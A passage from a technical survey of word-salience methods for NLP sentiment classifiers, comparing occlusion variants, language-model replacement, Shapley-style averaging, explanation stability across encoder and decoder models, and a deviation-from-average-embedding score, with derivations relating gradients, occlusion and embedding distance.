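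Mask tokens and attention masking worked best. Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but stops other positions from attending to the removed token. On SST-2, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more with deletion than with attention masking. Replacing removed words with words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

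That last result is surprising, because such words should look the most natural. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how familiar an input is. If a language model changes "it's a masterpiece" to "it's a failure", a classifier that correctly predicts "negative" is scored as wrong against the original label. Hase and colleagues also removed at least a fifth of the text, whereas single-word occlusion removes about a twentieth of a typical treebank sentence.

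### Sentences unlike the training data

How a word is removed matters because a network's output on strange input may have little to do with the missing word. Kim and colleagues argue that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar input, so an unimportant word can appear to contribute. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, while replacing the comma with "a" lowers it only to 0.977.

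*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a more systematic distortion, in which occlusion scores could measure the effect of bad grammar on the prediction. Suppose a model classifies every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Removing almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" then changes the prediction, so almost every word looks important. Every word in a negative review looks irrelevant, because the prediction stays negative whichever word is removed.

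Hase and colleagues accept that, for any single trained model, the drop in output is real whatever its cause, but they think people expect a salience score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurred in that training, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. Every salience score is then partly arbitrary. The objection is a good one, because two separately trained models could learn the same thing from the reviews and still produce different explanations.

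It is less clear how much the strangeness of the altered sentence matters when only one word is removed. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one token at a time from treebank sentences, and the accuracy of a BERT classifier fell by only 3.52 points, from 87.83%. It fell by 2.20 points when a language model replaced the token instead. They concluded that sentences missing one word aren't strange enough to need a replacement.

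However, accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. The fall from 0.979 to 0.890 in the comma example doesn't affect accuracy, but it could put a comma near the top of a ranking. SST-2 also includes phrases, so its classifiers are trained on some fragments. The output of a model trained only on complete reviews might change more when a word is removed.

Hase and colleagues propose changing the training instead. They add a second copy of each text to every batch, with most of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The method is attractive for people who train their own classifier, but it can't explain an existing model because retraining produces a different network.

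### Replacement by a language model

Both Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues fill the gap with words that BERT considers likely, and average the classifier's output over them:

$$f_c(x_{-i}) \approx \sum_v p(v \mid x_{-i})\, f_c(x_{-i}, v)$$

Here $v$ ranges over the vocabulary, and $p(v \mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for $v$ at position $i$. Harbecke and Alt subtract this average from the original probability. Kim and colleagues, who call the method input marginalization, compare log-odds.

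The full sum has 30,522 terms for each token. Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a probability above 0.00001, which left 791 per token on average and gave almost the same scores as the full sum. A 20-token sentence would still take nearly 16,000 runs, compared with 21 for deletion. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the ten most likely candidates, which would take 200 runs for a sentence of that length.

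The method's scores differ from those of simpler occlusion methods. Harbecke and Alt applied it to a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2 and correlated its scores with those of other methods for each sentence. The correlation averaged 0.52 with the method that deletes the word and 0.47 with the one that replaces it with the token for unknown words.

Their example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". "Forced" scores high only when a language model replaces it. Deleting it leaves "familiar and thoroughly condescending", which is just as negative. BERT's suggested replacements include "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", each of which made the classifier label the whole review positive. Deletion shows that the prediction doesn't depend on "forced", while replacement shows that a different word in its place could have changed the prediction. Both results are valid because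 the two methods compare the review with different alternatives.

Kim and colleagues report that their method gives less weight to irrelevant words than zero erasure does. Words that the treebank labels neutral scored 0.053 on average with their method and 0.175 with zero erasure. Their method also did better in a deletion test on 700 sentences, but the test favours it because both fill the gaps with BERT's suggestions.

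Some of the low scores for neutral words may have a less flattering explanation. If BERT gives the original word a probability $q$, the average includes the original sentence with weight $q$. In Harbecke and Alt's version the score becomes

$$R_i = (1 - q)\,\big(f_c(x) - \bar f\big)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output for all other candidates. In "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.979. The word therefore can't score above 0.021, even if the classifier relies on it completely.

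Pham and colleagues found that input marginalization gives scores near zero to words that are predictable from their context, even when the classifier changes. They replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights three times, and these words' scores stayed near zero each time. The problem is common, because BERT's first guess is the original word in about 49% of cases on the treebank. A score near zero is reasonable as a measure of the information a predictable word adds to its context, but it is wrong as an account of what the classifier uses.

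The scores also depend on a second model, the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier was the same. They regard the new scores as more reasonable, but the change came entirely from the language model, so we can't learn anything new about the classifier from it.

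Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization is better than deletion. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from every text and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores, to 76.2% with input marginalization and to 89.2% with random words. When they removed 20% or 30% of the words, deletion and input marginalization didn't differ significantly. For single words, replacement avoids the strange sentences that deletion can create but introduces a new bias, so plain deletion remains a sensible default.

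### When two words do the same work

Occlusion removes only one word at a time, a weakness that no replacement word can fix. Suppose a review contains two negative words, each of which adds 2 to the logit for "negative", and nothing else affects the logit. The probability of "negative" is 0.982 with both words present, 0.881 with one removed and 0.5 with both removed.

| Output compared | One word removed | Both removed |
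|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.101 | 0.482 |
| Erasure formula | 6.0 | 37 |

On the probability scale, each word scores 0.101, so their scores add up to 0.202, less than half of what the pair contributes. A reader of the heatmap might conclude that neither word matters much.

In this example saturation causes the shortfall, and measuring on the logit removes it. But changing the scale doesn't always help. If the network sets the logit to 4 whenever at least one negative word is present, removing one of two negative words changes nothing on any scale. Both words score 0, although together they determine the prediction. Delaunay gives a medical version, in which either of two warning signs means a patient needs immediate treatment. Occlusion also has trouble with other kinds of interaction, and it fails on a toy subtraction task in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

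When words are removed in sequence, their scores depend on the order. In the two-word example, the first removal lowers the probability by 0.101 and the second by 0.381, so whichever word is removed second looks almost four times as important as the other. Averaging over both orders removes this dependence. Each word then scores 0.241, and the two scores add up to the full drop of 0.482. This average is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

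KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model many times with different combinations of words removed. Delaunay tested it on decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text, with rules planted in the input. Its results depended on the scale even though it removes words together. When either of two triggers was enough to satisfy a rule, KernelSHAP recovered 89.3% to 100% of the pairwise interactions on the logit scale, but only 57.1% to 82.1% on the probability scale.

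In 2016, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction. Trying every combination is impossible for long texts, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose the words. The reward was $1/|D|$ if removing a set $D$ of words changed the label, and zero otherwise. In hotel reviews, the network picked out phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the service. Two redundant complaints would both end up in the set, whereas single-word occlusion might find neither.

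The objection about unfamiliar input is stronger when more words are removed. LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly altered texts, drops about half the words at a time. Pham and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on treebank sentences by 16.38 points, compared with 3.52 points for a single deletion. Language-model replacement did help LIME slightly but consistently in their retraining tests, but it did not improve LIME's agreement with human annotators.

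A large occlusion score shows that a trained network relies on a feature, but not that the task requires it. Li and colleagues also erased single dimensions of GloVe embeddings, a widely used set of ready-made word vectors, and found that one dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another dimension became dominant. A network trained without either dimension tagged parts of speech with an accuracy of 0.914, compared with 0.912 for the original network.

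### How stable are the scores?

An explanation is much less useful if a typing error changes it. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a small edit changes the highest-scoring word, which they call the flip rate. They computed deletion scores for two encoders and four decoders on SST-2, IMDB and a set of news articles. The edits included swapped letters, missing words, changed word order, synonyms, and translation into German and back. They tested 200 texts per dataset with 18 combinations of edit type and strength, for a total of 64,800 cases across the six models.

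| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | IMDB | All three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The top word changed in almost half of all cases in the encoders and in about one in eight in the decoders. Missing words affected the encoders most, with a flip rate of 0.834, compared with 0.198 for the decoders. Synonyms and back-translation changed the top word in only 2% to 3% of cases in either group. The decoders were more stable overall, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that explanations from the largest Llama model cost 636 times as much as those from BERT.

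Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoders are also far larger than the encoders, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and size. There are two more reasons to doubt the comparison. RoBERTa kept its predicted label in all 10,800 of its cases, even when a fifth of the words were missing. The paper also names only the general-purpose base versions of the encoders and reports neither sentiment training nor accuracy for them. A classifier with an untrained output layer could give nearly every text the same label, and its occlusion scores would be close to noise, which would explain both the constant predictions and the unstable explanations.

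The low flip rates of the decoders may be partly an artefact too. When several words tie for the highest score, a fixed rule picks one of them, such as the leftmost. If a decoder's probability stays at practically 1 whichever word is removed, many words tie, and the rule picks the same early word before and after the edit. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between encoders and decoders remained in cases where the predicted label stayed the same, but this check doesn't remove ties. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities would make ties rarer.

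## Distance from the average word vector as a salience measure

The deviation score requires only the embeddings, not a run of the model. Li and colleagues define it separately for each dimension. For dimension $j$ of word $i$ in a sentence of $N$ words, the score is

$$D_{ij} = \Big(e_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_{kj}\Big)^2$$

Their heatmap shows one cell for each dimension. Adding up the dimensions gives one number per word, the squared distance from the average embedding $\bar e$:

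$$D_i = \sum_j D_{ij} = \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2$$

Suppose the words of "I hate the movie" had the following two-dimensional embeddings, with an average of (-0.4, 0.1).

| Word | Embedding | Difference from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| hate | (-1.7, 0.1) | (-1.3, 0) | 1.69 |
| the | (0.1, -0.1) | (0.5, -0.2) | 0.29 |
| movie | (-0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.13 |

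"Hate" accounts for 72% of the total. The mean of the four scores is the variance of the embeddings in the sentence, so Li and colleagues call the measure variance-based.

Besides lacking a sign, the score is the same for every class, and shuffling the words doesn't change it.

### How the sentence affects the score

A word's score depends on its context only through the sentence average. If "good" lies at 1.6 on a single sentiment axis and the other words in "the film is good" lie at 0, the average is 0.4 and "good" scores (1.6 − 0.4)² = 1.44. In "the film is not good", with "not" also at 0, the average falls to 0.32 and the score of "good" rises to 1.64, even though the sentence is now negative. Adding any other word at 0 would have had the same effect.

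The network distinguishes the two sentences. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that their trained model computed for words and phrases, "not good" and "not nice" lay among the negative words. "Not bad" also lay closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, so the model had learned something subtler than reversing the sentiment of the word after "not". The network makes these distinctions in the layers above the embeddings, so the deviation score can't capture them.

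The only word in a one-word text is its own average, so it scores 0. Two words are always equally far from their midpoint, so both words in the text "not good" get the same score whatever their embeddings are.

The measure can also fail when sentiment words outnumber the rest. Suppose a review reads "dull ugly pointless film", where each adjective has a value of -2 and "film" has a value of 0. The average is -1.5, so each adjective scores 0.25 and "film" scores 2.25. The neutral word stands out because the others resemble each other. Measuring from the average of the whole vocabulary would avoid this problem, but a word's score would then no longer depend on its context.

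### The original evidence

In the 2015 paper, Li and colleagues found, based on a single figure, that the measure emphasised sentiment words well. They didn't report how often it does so or compare its rankings with changes in the model's predictions.

They restricted the measure to networks that learn their own embeddings and questioned how well it captures local composition, meaning the way neighbouring words combine. The printed text describes this as "clear", but the sentence is in a list of shortcomings and evidently should read "unclear". The example of "not good" suggests that the measure can't capture local composition, because a word's score depends on the other words only through their average.

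### Why training can make sentiment words stand out

Li and colleagues supposed that training pushes indicator words away from the others, but they didn't derive this. A very simple classifier shows how it could happen. Let it average the embeddings of a text and apply a vector of weights $w$:

$$s = w^\top \bar e, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of "positive", and the label $y$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to $s$ is $p - y$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore moves the embedding of each word in the text by

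$$\Delta e_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,(y - p)\,w$$

Training on a positive text moves the vectors of all its words along $w$, and training on a negative text moves them the opposite way. Early in training, $p$ is close to 0.5, so each occurrence of a word adds a step of about 0.5 in one direction or the other. "The" occurs about equally often in both classes, so its steps mostly cancel out. "Hate" occurs mainly in negative texts, so its steps add up. After many texts, "hate" has moved far along $-w$, while "the" has hardly moved.

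This simplified derivation holds $w$ fixed, treats all texts as equally long and ignores the embeddings' random initial values. It also averages the embeddings, whereas Li's networks passed them through recurrent layers.

More general work reaches a similar formula. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, studied a network that adds up embeddings and passes the sum through two layers. If all its parameters start close to zero, the embedding of word $s$ at first changes at the rate

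$$\frac{de_s}{dt} = r_s \Big(P^s - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\Big) M$$

where $r_s$ is the word's share of all word occurrences, $P^s$ is the distribution of labels over the texts that contain it, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $M$ is the product of the weight matrices above. The term in brackets measures how far the word's labels depart from an even spread. With two labels, this is the push derived above.

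The experiments used sequences of numbers instead of reviews. Some tokens had randomly drawn answers, so their label distributions were similar, and their embeddings stayed almost parallel. Tokens that stood for adding different amounts had different label distributions, and their embeddings separated early in training. This supports the most relevant part of the argument, that words with different label distributions move apart.

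Li's use of single words as training texts probably helped too. In a one-word text, the training update to the word's vector isn't divided among other words, so it is 20 times as strong as in a 20-word sentence. A network trained only on whole reviews gets no direct signal about single words, so its embeddings may move less, and more of the distance between them may come from their random starting positions.

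Label counts also miss words whose effect depends on their neighbours. If "not" occurred equally often in positive and negative reviews, its steps would cancel out even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Later training may change this. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) found that embeddings with a small starting scale first reflect the link between a token and the label, then increasingly reflect combinations of the label with other tokens. In an addition task, the embeddings of numbers first formed a smooth line and later also separated into odd and even. By analogy, "not" could begin to stand out once its combinations with "good" and "bad" shape its embedding. But the same process could make a word distinctive for reasons largely unrelated to its own sentiment.

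### Common words can move further

The push depends on how many more texts of one class than of the other contain the word, not on how reliably the word indicates a class. With $p = 0.5$, a rare word that occurs in 40 texts, all of them negative, gets a net push of size $40 \times 0.5 = 20$. A common word that occurs in 1,000 texts, 550 of them positive, gets a net push of size $550 \times 0.5 - 450 \times 0.5 = 50$.

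The common word moves two and a half times as far, although it is by far the weaker cue. If the sentence average lay near the starting point, the common word's deviation score would be about six times as high, because the score squares distances. This calculation makes the same simplifications as the training derivation, the weakest of which is the assumption that $p$ stays at 0.5.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved a closely related result for a one-layer attention model with a fixed output vector $v$. After a single step of gradient descent, the embedding of word $s$ is

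$$e_s^1 = e_s^0 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\alpha_s v + \text{error}$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the number of times the word occurs in positive texts, minus the number of times it occurs in negative texts, divided by the number of words in the whole dataset. The factor of one half again comes from $p = 0.5$. The lemma therefore contains both the reason the measure can work and the frequency problem.

The proof gives a weaker guarantee for networks of ordinary size. It bounds the error by $11\eta d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions. Since $\alpha_s$ can't exceed 1, the push is at most $\eta/2$. The error bound exceeds that unless $d$ is above about 234,000, and Li's embeddings had only 60 dimensions. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but only experiments can establish this.

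Wu and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer attention models on IMDB and Yelp reviews until the loss stopped improving. Word embeddings lined up with $v$ as the theory predicts, with positive words on one side and negative words on the other. The embeddings of strongly positive and strongly negative words also lined up with a second vector, which determines how much attention each word receives, so sentiment words can stand out in two directions.

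These plots provide little evidence about the frequency problem, however. Their horizontal axis divides the difference in counts by the word's total count, a scale chosen because it gives better visuals on real data. On that scale the rare word in the example lies at -1 and the common word at 0.1, which is the desired order. Wu and colleagues also removed stop words such as "the" and "of", whose high frequency should make the problem worst, and dropped every token that occurred fewer than 50 times, which excludes rare cues like the one in the example. Finally, they measured alignment with $v$, not distance from a sentence average.

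### What changes as training continues

The frequency problem should shrink as the predictions improve. The net push on the common word is $550 - 1{,}000\,\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability over the texts containing the word, and it reaches zero at $\bar p = 0.55$. The push on the rare word is $-40\,\bar p$, which disappears only as its $\bar p$ approaches 0. Frequency mainly affects how fast an embedding reaches its final position, which depends on the balance between the classes.

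*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) studies a different problem, but one of its findings fits this account. It reports that the aggregated gradient on a token's embedding during training falls as the token's frequency rises. It attributes this to further occurrences of a frequent token adding little new information.

The training algorithm also matters. Li and colleagues used AdaGrad, which divides each step by the square root of the sum of the squared gradients so far. If all the gradients for a word have the same size, its $t$-th occurrence moves each dimension of its vector by $\eta/\sqrt{t}$, so later occurrences move the vector less. The table compares the two algorithms while $p$ is still 0.5, assuming AdaGrad makes one update per occurrence and the texts come in random order. The two columns of pushes use different units, so values can only be compared within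 a column.

| Word | Positive texts | Push with plain gradient descent | Average push with AdaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 40 texts | 0% | 20 | 11.3 |
| In 1,000 texts | 55% | 50 | 6.2 |
| In 10,000 texts | 55% | 500 | 19.9 |

With AdaGrad, the rare word moves further than the word in 1,000 texts but less far than the word in 10,000 texts. The algorithm reduces the effect of frequency to roughly its square root. This may partly explain why the measure looked good in the original figure, and the same score could work less well in a network trained with plain gradient descent.

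### What the length of a word vector encodes

Most research on how far word vectors lie from a central point concerns embeddings trained on general text, without sentiment labels. The widely used *word2vec* method trains embeddings by predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Schakel and Wilson (2015) applied it to the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, and proposed vector length, together with frequency, as a measure of a word's significance.

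| Word | Occurrences | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| inflation | 571 | 4.64 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |

Words that occur in many different contexts have short vectors, because training pulls their vectors in different directions. "June" has one of the longest vectors in the collection because it appears almost only in notes about schools and conferences, while "may" is usually a verb. Vector length also tended to rise with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fall.

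Frequency and context are hard to separate in ordinary text, since common words also tend to have varied contexts. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated them by editing a large sample of Wikipedia. They replaced a word such as "protestant" with several invented tokens that shared its contexts but differed in frequency. Vector length grew roughly in proportion to frequency. When they held frequency constant and scattered some occurrences of a token at random through the text, its vector became shorter. A word can thus score high because it is common or because its contexts are distinctive, and vector length alone isn't enough to tell which.

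In one experiment, a meaningless token inserted at random places had a vector with a length of about 2.5 instead of 0, so the zero vector isn't the natural position of a word without meaning. This supports measuring distance from an average, as the deviation score does, rather than from zero.

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, give the distance a more exact meaning. They compare the distribution of words near $w$ with the distribution of words in the whole corpus. The difference between the two, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the information that seeing $w$ gives about its neighbours. For word2vec embeddings they derive

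$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx (u_w - \bar u)^\top G\,(u_w - \bar u)$$

where $u_w$ is the word's embedding, $\bar u$ is the average embedding weighted by frequency, and $G$ is the covariance matrix of a second set of vectors that the method learns for context words. Without $G$, the right-hand side would be a deviation score measured from the corpus average instead of the sentence average. Even the plain squared length followed the divergence closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.831 for words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

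Measures such as distance from the average word vector separate content words from grammatical filler, which is enough to make a heatmap look sensible. "The" had a divergence of 0.04, while "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, had one of 10.31. But among content words, such measures favour specific words over evaluative ones. After a correction for frequency, a randomly chosen proper noun had a longer vector than a randomly chosen adjective in about 73% of pairs. In a film review, an actor's name could easily outscore "dull".

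Some of the apparent information is an artefact of small samples. Rare words still had high divergences when Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus to remove any real link between neighbouring words. One of their corrections subtracts a low percentile of the values for words of similar frequency. The same correction would be easy to apply to deviation scores, but the bias there may be in the opposite direction, because the training derivation favours common words while sampling error favours rare ones.

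### Pre-trained and contextual embeddings

Many sentiment models start from embeddings trained on general text. If the classifier keeps them fixed, sentiment training can't move any word's vector away from the others. A sentiment classifier and a topic classifier with the same fixed embeddings would give identical deviation scores for a review, even if their predictions differed. If training adjusts the embeddings slightly, most of a word's distance from the average may still come from the original vectors.

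In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the word vectors in each set of pre-trained embeddings they examined share a common vector, whose length is between about a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. This doesn't affect the deviation score, because the common vector is also part of the average and cancels when the average is subtracted. But they also found that much of the remaining variation lies in a few directions, the strongest of which largely encode word frequency. Squared distances emphasise such directions, so a deviation score on pre-trained embeddings may partly measure how common each word is.

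Mu and Viswanath removed the common vector and the two or three strongest directions from 300-dimensional embeddings. Text classifiers then did better in 34 of 40 combinations of embeddings, dataset and architecture, and about equally well in the other six. The removed components were evidently of little use for classification. They can nevertheless dominate the distance from the average word vector, which counts against that distance as a salience measure, although a classifier trained on the original embeddings may still use them.

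The same objections apply to transformers, because their input embeddings usually come from pre-training on word prediction. One could instead compute deviations using vectors from a higher layer, which reflect context. But each of these vectors contains information from other positions, so a high score at "movie" might be due to "hate". Computing them also requires running the network, so the measure loses its main practical advantage.

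Distance in a language model's final layer would not necessarily indicate sentiment either. Oyama and colleagues extended their theory to the final vectors of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2, where the divergence compares the model's word prediction at one position with a typical prediction. The squared distance from a reference vector approximately tracked this divergence, though less closely than in word2vec. Positions far from the reference vector are therefore those where the model makes an unusual word prediction, such as when a decoder reads "Van" and is almost certain that "Damme" comes next.

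*Contextual Salience for Fast and Accurate Sentence Vectors* (2018) describes the later method most similar to the deviation score. It builds sentence vectors by weighting words by how unusual their vectors are, on the grounds that unusual vectors have a disproportionate effect on the vector of a phrase. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where word vectors vary a lot. This should weaken the frequency directions that Mu and Viswanath identified. The distance can be measured from the average word vector of the sentence or of the whole training set.

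*Contextual Salience for Fast and Accurate Sentence Vectors* uses its weights to improve the input to a classifier, not to explain the output of an existing one. Good classification with these weights would show that unusual words are informative in general, but a particular sentiment model could still rely on quite different words.

No one appears to have tested the original deviation score quantitatively on sentiment models since the 2015 figure. A useful test would include a baseline that needs no network, such as the difference between a word's counts in positive and negative training texts. If the deviation score were no better than this baseline at predicting which words a model relies on, computing it from the model's embeddings would add nothing.

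## How the three measures are related mathematically

A single equation relates the gradient, occlusion and the deviation score if occlusion uses the sentence's average embedding as its baseline. This holds even though the gradient is found by differentiating the model's output, occlusion by rerunning the model, and the deviation score without using the output.

### One equation for three measures

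Hold the other words of a sentence fixed and treat the class score $S_c$ as a function of one word's embedding $e$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $S_c$ at $e$ and $\bar e$ the average embedding of the sentence. Occlusion replaces $e$ with $\bar e$ and records how far the class score falls. If the function is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$S_c(e) - S_c(\bar e) = g^\top (e - \bar e) - \tfrac{1}{2}(e - \bar e)^\top H\,(e - \bar e)$$

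Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point on the line between the two vectors. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes. When the curvature is small, the first term on the right accounts for nearly all of the occlusion score. That term is a product of three factors:

$$g^\top (e - \bar e) = \lVert g \rVert \, \sqrt{D}\, \cos\theta$$

The first factor is the gradient norm, $D$ is the word's deviation score, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the displacement $e - \bar e$. On a hillside, the gradient norm would be the steepness of the slope and $\sqrt{D}$ the distance walked. The change in height also depends on direction, because someone who walks far across a steep slope without going uphill or downhill stays at the same height. Occlusion measures the actual change in height, including the effect of any bends in the slope.

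With a zero vector as the baseline, the first-order term becomes $g^\top e$, which is gradient times input. In their lecture slides *Propagation-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) also describe gradient times input as an approximation to setting the input to zero.

The equation doesn't cover deletion in general, because a deleted word leaves no vector in its place, but it does cover deletion in models that average their embeddings before doing anything else. In these models, deleting a word has the same result as replacing it with the average of the other words. The deviation score uses an average that includes the word itself, which shrinks every displacement in a sentence of $N$ words by the same factor, $(N-1)/N$, and so leaves the ranking by distance unchanged. The average is therefore a natural baseline for these models.

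### A four-word example

Consider a linear model that adds the two-dimensional embeddings of the words in "I hate the movie" and applies the weights (-1, 0) to get the class score for "negative". The model ignores the second dimension, which might encode the topic. The average embedding is (-0.5, 0.75).

| Word | Embedding | Gradient norm | Deviation score | Occlusion by zero | Occlusion by the average |
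|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | -0.5 |
| hate | (-2, 0) | 1 | 2.81 | 2 | 1.5 |
| the | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | -0.5 |
| movie | (0, 3) | 1 | 5.31 | 0 | -0.5 |

The gradient norm can't rank the words, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. The deviation score puts "movie" first, although the model gives it no weight. The displacement of "movie" from the average, (0.5, 2.25), is long but almost at right angles to the gradient. Its cosine with the gradient is -0.22, compared with 0.89 for "hate". Both forms of occlusion put "hate" first.

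These differences arise because the measures compute different quantities. Approximation error does not contribute, since the first-order term is exact in a linear model.

With the average word vector as baseline, "I", "the" and "movie" appear to count against "negative". This is because the average contains a quarter of "hate", so replacing a neutral word with it makes the sentence more negative. In a linear model, changing the baseline from zero to the average subtracts the same constant from every word's score (0.5 in this case). This doesn't change the ranking from most positive to most negative score, but it can change the ranking by absolute value.

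The scores in the last column sum to zero because deviations from an average cancel out, which is always the case in a linear model that adds up its embeddings. The scores show which words are more negative than the rest of the sentence but not how negative the sentence is, so every word in a review made up entirely of equally negative words would score 0.

### When the rankings must agree

The deviation score went wrong in the example because "movie" differed from the other words in a direction the model ignores. Suppose instead that the embeddings differ only along the model's weight vector $w$, so that word $i$ lies at a signed distance $t_i$ from the average in that direction. Then

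$$D_i = t_i^2, \qquad R_i = \lVert w \rVert\, t_i, \qquad |R_i| = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{D_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the occlusion score with the average as baseline. In a linear model, the deviation score and the size of this occlusion score must then rank the words identically. If "movie" lay at (0, 0) in the example, "hate" would have a deviation score of 2.25 and the other words 0.25, matching occlusion scores of 1.5 and -0.5.

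Training from scratch produces roughly this arrangement, because every update in the simple averaging classifier moves a word's embedding along $w$. The random starting values add differences in other directions. If these values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of 60 dimensions, the 59 directions other than $w$ add about $59\sigma^2$ to every word's deviation score. Only the variation in this amount between words, about $11\sigma^2$, can affect the ranking. A sentiment word therefore needs to lie more than about $3.3\sigma$ from the average along $w$ to stand out clearly from this noise.

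The guarantee is even weaker for a recurrent network because its gradient differs from word to word. Two words at the same distance from the average word vector can therefore have very different effects on the output.

Two measures can agree perfectly and still produce a ranking that isn't useful. In the earlier example "dull ugly pointless film", with each adjective at -2 and "film" at 0 on a single axis, the deviation score ranked "film" first. With a weight of -1, occlusion by the average gives each adjective 0.5 and "film" -1.5, so it also ranks "film" first by absolute value. Occlusion by zero gives each adjective 2 and "film" 0, so it ranks the adjectives first. The deviation score and occlusion by the average agree because both use the average word vector as their reference point, which is a poor choice for this sentence.

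Ancona and colleagues proved a more general result about agreement, using a property they call Sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores add up to the change in output when all $n$ are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies this for single features by construction. No method in their comparison satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, because one score per word can't capture how words interact. In the linear case, all the methods give the same scores.

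Their comparison covers occlusion, gradient times input and three other signed methods that measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline. It excludes the gradient norm and the deviation score, which is why they can still disagree with occlusion in the four-word example. The theorem supports using gradient times input in place of occlusion in nearly linear models, but not using the gradient norm.

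Ancona and colleagues found a sentiment model that behaves almost linearly. For each set size, they drew a hundred random sets of features and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the change in output. For their very shallow network on IMDB reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results, with the highest possible correlation at almost every size. They concluded that each word contributes to this network's output independently of its context. The choice among signed methods hardly matters for such a network, but the network can't learn that "not" changes the effect of "good".

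A network trained on a linear task isn't necessarily linear, so gradient times input and occlusion can disagree. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, small LSTMs learned to add two numbers that appeared at random positions in a sequence, and both measures recovered the numbers. When the task was subtraction, which is also linear, occlusion failed. Whether the two measures agree depends on how the network behaves between the input and the baseline, which the task alone doesn't determine.

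### How far curvature can mislead the gradient

In the redundancy example, the first-order term underestimates how much removing a word changes the probability. Two negative words each add 2 to the logit, which gives "negative" a probability $p$ of 0.982. The logit is linear in the two words, so the gradient estimate of one word's effect on the logit is exactly 2. The derivative of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.018, so the estimated effect on the probability is $2 \times 0.018 \approx 0.035$. The true effect of removing the word is 0.101, almost three times as large. Including the second-order term, evaluated at the original input, raises the estimate only to 0.069.

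Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give a formula for this error in language models. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the original embeddings and the embeddings after masking. The error of the gradient estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Delta^\top H \Delta\right| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert H \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

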